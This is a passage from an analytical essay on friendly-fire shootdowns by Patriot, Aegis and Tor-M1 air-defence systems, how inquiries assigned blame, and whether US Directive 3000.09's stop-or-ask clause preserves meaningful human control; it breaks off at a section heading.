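After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any battery fired. They ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby but, according to Hawley, left the computers in automatic mode. A battery could fire only after someone switched a launcher back to ready.

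On 2 April 2003 the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

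Hawley's two accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that an interceptor fired at a false missile track had hit the F/A-18 by chance. In the later account, no operator saw the aircraft mislabeled on a screen. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what it had hit.

The standby order was meant to make the system wait for an operator's approval, instead of firing unless an operator stopped it. But the computer would fire once the launchers were ready, while the tactical director thought that readying them came before the decision to fire. The director either did not know the batteries' mode or had forgotten it. Time pressure matters less here than in the Tornado case, because the director did not realise that the order to ready the launchers was the decisive one. After that,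 the only remaining chance was to abort the interceptor in flight.

The case shows that the label "consent role" can be misleading, because a person can formally approve an engagement without knowing it if the design attaches the approval to an action that usually means something else. The Therac-25's "proceed" key posed a similar problem.

### What the inquiries found

The official American explanation for the Tornado shootdown was the narrowest. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the aircraft's transponder had failed, leading the Patriot system to misidentify the jet, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found that the Patriot crew had "fired in perceived self-defense, in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement" and had not been negligent. It said that nobody had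 been charged or disciplined.

The transponder explains why the crew got no friendly reply, but not why the computer classified the aircraft as a missile. The British board found that the computer classified objects by how they flew, using criteria that covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The board agreed that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, but found the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. It also listed the battery's missing equipment, its training and the aircraft's transponder among the causes.

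The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. It reported in a public summary that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, a problem already seen in exercises before the war. It also criticised the largely automatic operating procedure, in which operators were trained to trust the software. Hawley quotes its recommendations that Patriot move towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and that crews train on confusing scenarios containing surprises.

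Hawley's 2007 report goes furthest back, tracing a chain of decisions that began long before the war. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school had asked him how the branch reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, so he left the operators' individual actions to other inquiries. The designers automated the system without working out which tasks they were leaving to the operators or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified objects, but the developers did not fully fix this, and the warnings did not reach training or procedures. The Army drilled its crews in routines, and its own board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery and the battalion.

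None of these accounts accuses the Tornado's crew of breaking a rule. They disagree about where to start the explanation, and Central Command started with the aircraft that was shot down. The British board's account of that night is the most convincing because it explains both the wrong symbol and why the Patriot crew could not check it. Hawley's account better explains why two such different errors happened within two weeks.

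Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army and the shootdowns proved him right. But he wrote the warning 11 years earlier, so it was not hindsight. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley himself makes the smaller claim that specialists can predict the kinds of error operators will make, but not how many or when.

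Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the war, and two were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the Army considered unacceptable. The other nine were ballistic missiles, and Hawley counts all of those engagements as successful. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot batteries, which gave the radars millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft as an enemy. By that measure, mistakes were extremely rare. This helps explain why the crews trusted the screen, since an operator might work for years without seeing a wrong classification. Loss of vigilance was only one of several causes, however, and the crews also lacked the information to correct the error.

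### Whether the operators made anything safer

The crew's presence did not save the Tornado. The computer had classified it as a threat, so an unattended battery in automatic mode would presumably have fired too. An unattended battery in semi-automatic mode would not have fired, but it would not have fired at a real anti-radiation missile either. The crew could do better than an unattended battery only if it could tell the Tornado from a missile, and that night it had no means of doing so.

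Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. American systems of this kind had to remain under "positive human control", but he says nobody had clearly defined the term and officials considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. This is the clearest description in any of the cases so far of a human role that provides mainly legal cover. It is one insider's judgment, though, and he does not claim that anyone put operators there to blame them.

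After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. Patriot did not fire again in that war, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. He thinks the coalition was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came. Requiring consent prevented further shootdowns here only by giving up most of the protection Patriot was meant to provide.

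The Army also changed its training. Crews practised situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications, and more people checked each decision to fire. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But training was not much longer by 2017, and he reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

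### The Patriot crews and Elish's argument

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little control in Elish's sense, because its display was wrong, its equipment was incomplete, and it had a minute to act. Her three conditions for a crumple zone were also roughly present, since the accident was highly visible, the crew had partial knowledge, and the computer applied its criteria as programmed. Yet Central Command cleared the crew, which counts against the idea that the person nearest the machine generally takes the blame, and against the conditions she drew from three civilian accidents.

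The finding that cleared the Patriot crew should not be given too much weight. Central Command published it nearly 14 months after the Tornado was shot down, so it cannot show whom newspapers or the dead men's families blamed at first. The Army had also trained the crew, bought the system and approved the rules, so clearing the crew for obeying those rules put no pressure on anyone above it. Those who wrote the rules were not punished. The outcome looks more like a responsibility gap than a moral crumple zone, because two men died, several organisations had contributed, and nobody was personally held responsible.

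The F/A-18 shootdown fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better. The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. The board thought there was enough evidence at the time to stop it. Hawley called this judgment "an obvious example of hindsight bias" and thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand.

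Hawley's defence is only partly convincing. The tactical director gave the order that fired the missile, and knowing which mode the batteries were in was a basic part of the job. But the board criticised the officer's conduct in the last few seconds, when only a quick and confident decision could have saved the pilot, rather than the order itself. Commanders had created the danger several days earlier, with more time to think, by combining automatic mode with launchers on standby. If the reprimand was the only sanction the board proposed, the officer was a moral crumple zone, though one who was partly at fault.

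### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, USS Gettysburg was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts against air attack. The ships were fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was firing drones and missiles at them. Gettysburg used Aegis, a combat system that brings together radar tracks, identification signals and weapons. USS Vincennes carried an earlier version when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

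On the night of 21 December (UTC), F/A-18s were returning to the carrier after a mission. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg's screens showed them as "unknown" contacts and that the team in its combat information centre, the room where the crew directs combat, mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Aegis had failed to identify the aircraft as friendly, but the label "unknown" was accurate, if incomplete, and the mistaken idea that they were missiles came from the crew.

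TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* goes through the Navy's investigation in detail. Almost every source of information that could have corrected the crew was unreliable that night:

- The ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes displaying out-of-date signals or not matching them to the shared picture of the airspace.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been degraded for weeks. It went down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. that evening.
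- The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Operators in the combat information centre had also changed shifts while the jets were returning, and the new ones did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). People on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators nevertheless found "multiple data points" that should have shown the contacts were friendly.

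The ship fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew of one jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

At 11:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the fight, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. This was a serious failure, because the ship might have fired again. But both missiles were in the air within about a minute, so a faster order could have helped the second jet at most. For the first jet, the most important mistake was the decision to fire.

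### What the Navy found about the captain

The commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, decided to fire, so he had a consent role. Investigators found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They attributed this partly to earlier decisions, some beyond his control, and concluded that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting.

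Much of the evidence supports Hodges. Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days and had not taken part in planning that night's mission. When commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships, Hodges was surprised and called his superiors to object. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

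But Hodges had more control than the Patriot crews. A ship's captain is responsible for how well the crew is trained and whether it knows which equipment is broken, and the investigators found that he could have understood and reduced both problems. An operator who inherits a faulty display at the start of a shift can't do that. It is unclear whether Hodges had enough time to check the contacts that night, because accounts of the investigation don't give the time between the first alert and the decision, but this doesn't affect his longer-term responsibility for the crew's preparation.

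Hodges left the command a little more than a month later, "after a standard two-year tour" according to The Washington Times. Air Force Times mentions his departure directly after the investigators' criticism, which makes it look like a punishment. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" against all the operators involved, but the Navy blacked out the names and penalties in the published report, so readers cannot tell whether junior operators were punished more heavily than the officers above them.

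Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, publicly accepted some blame. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, given its proficiency and the condition of its equipment. Superiors in the other cases seldom admitted as much. Aircrew in the strike group had complained of a lack of accountability, and some of their private accounts of the shooting had reached social media before the Navy published its report.

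U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is less balanced than the investigation. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough, but it does not mention the faulty identification system or data network. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* has the same emphasis in its headline. Elish found the same pattern in the coverage of Three Mile Island. However, Navy officers described the faults to reporters on the day the Navy published the report, so it was not hiding them.

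The Gettysburg case supports Elish's account of publicity better than her account of control. The public version of the story emphasised people over equipment, but the person named most often had real authority over both. The operators closest to the screens come closer to fitting her definition, but they remain anonymous.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the night of 1 March 2026, Eastern time, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait during the US campaign against Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot them down by mistake, which could mean a ground battery or an aircraft, and that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) considered a Kuwaiti Patriot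 battery more likely, but noted that the *Wall Street Journal*'s anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also names an F/A-18, citing a Congressional Research Service list that was compiled from press reports and official statements and so is not independent confirmation. The F/A-18 explanation is better supported, and if it is correct, a pilot fired the missiles and the incident is not evidence about crews supervising an automated battery.

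## The shooting down of Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176. Both crews were expecting an attack and mistook an airliner climbing out of a nearby airport for a threat. The US government punished nobody for the first shootdown, while an Iranian court sentenced the missile unit's commander to 13 years in prison for the second.

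### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 6:47 UTC, 27 minutes late. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the strait. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what followed.

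The ship's Aegis combat system detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and the crew began radio warnings about two minutes later. At about 6:50 the sailor in charge of identifying aircraft saw a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s had used, and announced a possible F-14. The captain, Will Rogers III, told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and they agreed provided he warned it first. When another officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

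Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had picked up no fighter radar from it. He decided to fire at about 6:54, when the aircraft was some ten miles away and still not answering. Two missiles hit it eight miles from the ship.

Fogarty calculated that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles. Rogers gave most of his attention to the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turns threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

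### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to almost 13,000 feet at launch | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | One code, in the mode that civilian aircraft use | Also a military code linked to F-14s |
| Course | Inside the airway, three to four miles from its centre line | Turning out of the airway to attack |

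The transponder error probably arose because the sailor's identification device kept listening at a fixed distance while the airliner flew on. He had pointed it at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move it for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought it had picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal could carry unusually far in that day's weather. Aegis's automatic queries received only the airliner's own code.

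The altitude error is harder to explain. The reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer relaying data over the ship's internal circuit, began to report a descent, and by the end he was shouting. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after his first report of a descent. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have misread his display, or read out the falling distance, which others took for the altitude. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced of an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it.

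Some of the testimony may also describe a later moment. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human control over air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) blame the altitude error partly on Aegis. The system first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131, the number that another American ship, USS Sides, was using. The old number went to a US Navy jet landing on an aircraft carrier, so anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen the jet instead.

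Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. At about 6:52, one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so it cannot explain the reports of 7,800 feet. The investigators also found no sign that the data link between the ships had confused two aircraft.

### Clearing the crew

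Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He found that several of the crew had made mistakes but had not been negligent, and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed, and held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gunfight and for letting an airliner take off into it.

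The only reprimand Crist wanted was a letter of censure, which he wrote to the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names this officer as Commander Lustig. He had passed on the reports of a descent without checking the read-out in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crowe objected that such letters were meant as private advice, which was impossible with so much public attention, and that the officer's conduct was not culpable. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, ordered the letter withdrawn. Rogers remained in command until 1989, and the Navy later decorated him with the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's captain.

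The generals and admirals disagreed about whether the crew's errors had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading for his ship and did not answer warnings. Crowe was defending the captain, but his argument reflects badly on the people who wrote the rules and planned the operation. If he was right, a crew that had read every display correctly would probably have fired too. The aircraft's silence was also weak evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty thought its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency during the busy climb, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

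The frigate USS Sides provides some evidence against Crowe's view. It was about 18 miles away, had no Aegis and shared data with Vincennes over the link. Two of its crew recalled judging the aircraft to be an airliner carrying pilgrims, and its captain decided it was no threat, partly because it was at 11,000 feet and emitting no fighter radar. But Sides was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. People could judge the aircraft correctly from the available data, though perhaps not under the conditions Rogers faced.

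### A crumple zone in the explanation

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, which drew on leaks from Fogarty's investigation, reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the shootdown would discredit Aegis. But blame, the magazine wrote, "fell not on the machines but on the men who were operating them".

The same officials who praised the equipment also wanted to change it. The ship's large screens that Rogers and his advisers used could not show altitude, so they had to look for it on a small read-out. After visiting a mock-up, Crowe concluded that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and he recommended adding altitude to the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci promised to modify the displays and to test operators psychologically. According to Bode and Watts, a seven-year research project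 followed and led to changes in how Aegis presents information. As with Elish's certified autopilots, the finding that the equipment "functioned as designed" is little evidence about whether its design contributed to the shootdown.

The official explanation of the Vincennes case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, and the crew faced almost no consequences. Official accounts described the operators' mistakes in detail and treated the equipment's weaknesses more gently. But the captain's adviser had a read-out in front of him showing the correct altitude, and the crew had full authority not to fire, so the blame they received was not entirely misplaced. Most of the official blame went to Iran, which is outside the system that Elish's idea describes.

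Some Americans were uneasy at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee planned his own investigation. Clearing the operators did not shift responsibility to the people who had trained and deployed them. The same was true of the Patriot crews whom Central Command cleared in 2004.

### The missile unit outside Tehran

On the night of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for an American counterattack. A few hours later Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's main international airport. About five minutes later, a Tor-M1 unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian military, hit it with a missile. The Tor-M1 is a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.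 Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had struck the aircraft, then admitted it and blamed human error.

In July 2020, Iran's civil aviation authority set out the chain of mistakes that led to the shooting down of Flight 752. The air defence crew had moved their vehicle and failed to realign its radar with north, according to Janes (2020), a defence publisher. The airliner was flying away from the airport to the southeast, but it seemed to be approaching from the southwest. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the error as 107 degrees. The crew tried to report the target to the air defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the recordings indicate that the message never arrived. The centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier, so it might have recognised the mistake.

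Iranian procedure forbade individual units to fire without an explicit order, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). The operator fired without one, kept tracking the aircraft, and fired a second missile.

It is uncertain how long the operator had to decide. Bode and Watts cite press accounts, including one based on a senior Iranian commander's statement, that put it at about ten seconds, which is hardly enough time to investigate a strange reading. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of Iran's account, in which the crew tried to contact headquarters and got no answer before firing. It certainly does not include the time before the second missile, which the operator fired after the first had probably hit. The crew also had much longer to find the underlying fault, because the radar was misaligned before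 the airliner took off.

### What the Canadian investigators added

Many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents, and the Canadian government appointed its own Forensic Team to examine the evidence. Iran's final report had named the operator's actions as the primary cause. In the team's summary of that report, the operator misaligned the unit, failed to get a message through, misidentified the airliner and fired in breach of procedure. *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* (Canada's Forensic Team, 2021), published three months after Iran's report, accepted much of this account but objected that it went no further than the operator.

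The misalignment had probably gone unnoticed for about six hours, according to the Forensic Team. Other flights had left the same airport that morning before Flight 752, and Iran's rules required units to consult the command above them to tell civilian aircraft from hostile ones. The investigators inferred that the unit and its command had very likely been in contact several times about those flights, but Iran did not release the communications that would confirm this. An error of 105 degrees, the figure Iran gave in its later account, should have been obvious to the command. If the unit was out of contact, that would explain why its command missed the error, but it would also have been a failure of command.

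*Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the same report, adds that a military coordination centre had civilian radar data and Flight 752's details. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed them to the missile unit. The Iranian military therefore had the information that would have saved the aircraft, just as Vincennes had Flight 655's correct altitude. But the officers on Vincennes had that altitude on their own consoles, while the Iranian operator may never have had access to the information.

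### Thirteen years for the commander

In April 2023 Iran's judiciary announced that a court had convicted ten members of the armed forces. The commander of the Tor-M1 unit received 13 years in prison, and the other nine received between one and three years. The judiciary said the commander had fired without permission and against orders.

The main association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham. The families argue that the court punished low-ranking men to protect the senior officers who put the air defences on alert and the officials who kept the airspace open. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, publicly accepted responsibility in January 2020 but faced no charge and kept his post until an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025.

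The verdict is defensible on the facts Iran has published. The rule against firing without an order existed for this kind of uncertainty, and it still applied when the radio link failed. Because the unit needed consent from headquarters to fire, the default was safe, and silence meant it should hold fire. Unlike the crew of Flight 447, the commander could have avoided the disaster simply by waiting, without having to understand a confusing machine.

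Hajizadeh's words weaken that defence. As Bode and Watts quote him, the network had told units several times that cruise missiles were coming, and the alert was at its highest level, "where you should just press a button". A commander who hears that from his superiors may reasonably doubt that the written rule still applies. Both accounts can be true if Iran had strict rules on paper but expected something else in practice, which would make the senior officers at least as responsible as the man who fired. He would still share the blame, because he fired twice at an aircraft he had not identified.

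On this evidence, the families' objection is stronger as a complaint that senior officers were not tried than as a defence of the men who were. Senior officers are sometimes convicted in such cases. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence for helping to bring in and use the launcher. Investigators have not publicly identified its crew. If prosecutors had caught the crew first, the trial might have been more like the Iranian one.

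The remaining proceedings are against Iran as a state. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. They argue, among other things, that Iran failed to hold a fair and transparent prosecution. They also complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, whose council decided in March 2025 that it had jurisdiction. Iran appealed that decision to the International Court. Iran had earlier sued the United States in the same court over Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid compensation to the victims' families without admitting legal responsibility.

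### How much the machines decided

Aegis tracked the airliner, gave it a track number and displayed its data, but could not identify the type of aircraft. The crew labelled the target, first as an assumed enemy and then as an F-14, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. He had a consent role, and the automation never handed a task back to anyone. Aegis contributed to the error by displaying the correct altitude in the wrong place, and perhaps by changing the track number without making this clear.

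Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the Tor-M1's operation was automatic. In its automatic mode the system can target anything that does not identify itself as friendly, and it can reportedly launch as little as eight seconds after identifying a target. Bode and Watts suggest that an inexperienced crew may have let it fire by accident. But they think it more likely that the crew was operating it manually, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused the two. Iran's account also describes a person who tried to call headquarters and then chose to fire.

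The shooting down of Flight 752 therefore fits Elish's argument about blame much better than her argument about automation. A court punished the man nearest the weapon most heavily, while the people who had set up the situation faced no trial. But he had real control over the launch, and on Iran's account his screen showed a false direction because people had failed to align the radar. Armies punished junior soldiers for their superiors' failures long before they had computers. A crew with an old anti-aircraft gun, a badly set compass and a broken telephone could have made the same mistake and received the same sentence.

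### Bode and Watts on meaningless control

Bode and Watts conclude more broadly that human control over specific decisions to fire has in some situations become "meaningless". They base this on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems around the world and four cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. Operators formally keep the final decision, but the systems are too fast and complex for them to exercise real control. As designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them, a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex". Bode and Watts argue that governments have accepted this without debating it, and that the practice now sets a standard for what counts as adequate human control.

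Much like Elish, Bode and Watts argue that individual operators at the bottom of the chain of command often answer for failures in how others designed and run the systems. Borrowing another writer's phrase, they suggest that operators may in some ways serve as "ethical cover" for a mostly mechanical act. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, have an adequate grasp of the situation, and be able to question the machine's output.

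Reaction times are the strongest part of Bode and Watts's case. Several short-range systems in the catalogue, such as the Crotale, the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to firing at it. That is only about twice as long as distracted drivers needed just to touch the controls. An operator who has to work out in that time whether a symbol is a missile or an airliner can at best stop an engagement that already looks wrong. The figures are uncertain because Bode and Watts rely on open sources that include manufacturers' publicity, and they acknowledge gaps. A crew can also have much longer than the system's fastest reaction time, since it can watch an aircraft approach for minutes before the system has to act.

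The Vincennes case does not support Bode and Watts's claim well. Rogers had minutes, and his crew had accurate data and the power to hold fire. They acknowledge that others classify the case as "under-trust", in which people disregard correct information from the machine, but Bode and Watts prefer to blame the complexity of the interaction between people and machine. That explanation is fair if the change of track number misled the crew, but otherwise it is too vague to test. They also contradict themselves about the central fact, whether the airliner was climbing or descending. In their account of the shootdown, Aegis shows it climbing, as the recordings do, but in a later passage on Patriot they write that Aegis correctly showed it descending, which would mean the crew's reports were right.

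The Vincennes crew lacked a grasp of the situation and the habit of checking, two of the three things that Bode and Watts want the law to require. The case therefore supports their remedy better than their diagnosis. It also shows a danger in the remedy, because more human judgement does not help when humans introduce the error. The 290 people killed might have lived if the captain had seen only the machine's data.

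Flight 752 fits the claim somewhat better. If the ten-second figure is right, the operator had little time, and the unit had no picture of the civilian traffic around it. But the failure was in communication and discipline, and Bode and Watts cannot show that automation caused it without knowing which mode the system was in, which they call unclear.

Bode and Watts's choice of cases is a wider problem, because all four ended with the wrong aircraft destroyed. The study therefore cannot show how often operators used their control well, the same gap that NASA's researchers found in accident statistics about pilots. Bode and Watts also list as a similar case Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter pilot shot down in 1983 on orders from the ground, with no automated battery involved. Militaries shot down airliners by mistake when people made every decision, so a trend towards less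 control needs evidence from before and after automation, which the catalogue does not contain.

Bode and Watts's best evidence is the 2003 Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew could not check the computer's mistake. Their conclusion is also convincing for short-range systems in automatic mode, such as those that protect ships from missiles. With six seconds between detection and launch, people can realistically decide only whether and where to switch on automatic mode, and neither airliner case tests how well they make that decision.

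## The Pentagon rule that a weapon must stop or ask its operator

Bode and Watts want the law to ensure that operators understand air-defence systems and can question them. The United States already has an internal policy with some of the same aims, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. Under its handback requirement, a weapon that cannot carry out an attack as its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from its operator.

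Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, so a newer version may already have replaced the 2023 one.

### What the clause requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. The weapon must complete an engagement (an attack on a target) within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

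Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy a radar inside a marked area within half an hour. If the drone has not found the radar when the time is up, the mission must end unless a person extends it. A computer cannot grant the extension, because the directive defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revised directive had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the definition of "operator" makes the change harmless.

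Because the weapon must "obtain" input, a plain reading is that it must stop if it asks and receives none. The clause applies only when the weapon cannot keep within its limits, so it does not cover a weapon that misidentifies a target while staying within them. The Patriot computer that classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile had no difficulty completing the engagement, so the clause would probably not have stopped it.

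Other paragraphs deal with the people around the weapon:

- The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". It must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.
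- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's own announcement, notes that the revision kept this duty.

The directive's paragraph on training addresses the failures of 2003 better than its stop-or-ask clause does. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system without question, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to teach them the system's limits. But the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment or care.

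### The clause as a safety rule

A person's decision to attack goes out of date. The commander knew roughly who was near the radar when sending the drone, but an hour later friendly troops or a column of refugees may have moved in. The clause confines the weapon to the conditions that a person considered. It also limits the damage from a software fault, because a weapon that must stop at the limits of its area and time cannot keep attacking one wrong target after another.

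The operator may also have information the machine lacks. On the night of the Tornado shootdown, other units shared a picture of the airspace that the battery's computer didn't have. A request for input also directs the operator's attention to the problem when it matters. Pipkorn's driving tests suggest that this works better than supervising without prompts.

Under this rule, an attacking weapon does not depend on anyone reacting quickly. If the operator is slow, asleep or out of radio contact, the attack ends and a target such as an enemy radar survives. The weapon is similar to a car that stops when its driver fails to respond.

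The directive also covers the interaction between person and machine, which Elish found missing from autopilot certificates. It lists "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors and jamming, and the armed services must design weapons to reduce the probability and consequences of all these failures. The Federation of American Scientists quoted a nearly identical list from the 2012 version. On paper, then, a misleading screen counts as a weapon failure that the service developing the weapon should have prevented. The duty of care covers the officers who authorise and direct an attack as well as the operator. These two provisions suggest that the rule was not written only to shift blame downwards.

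### The clause as legal cover

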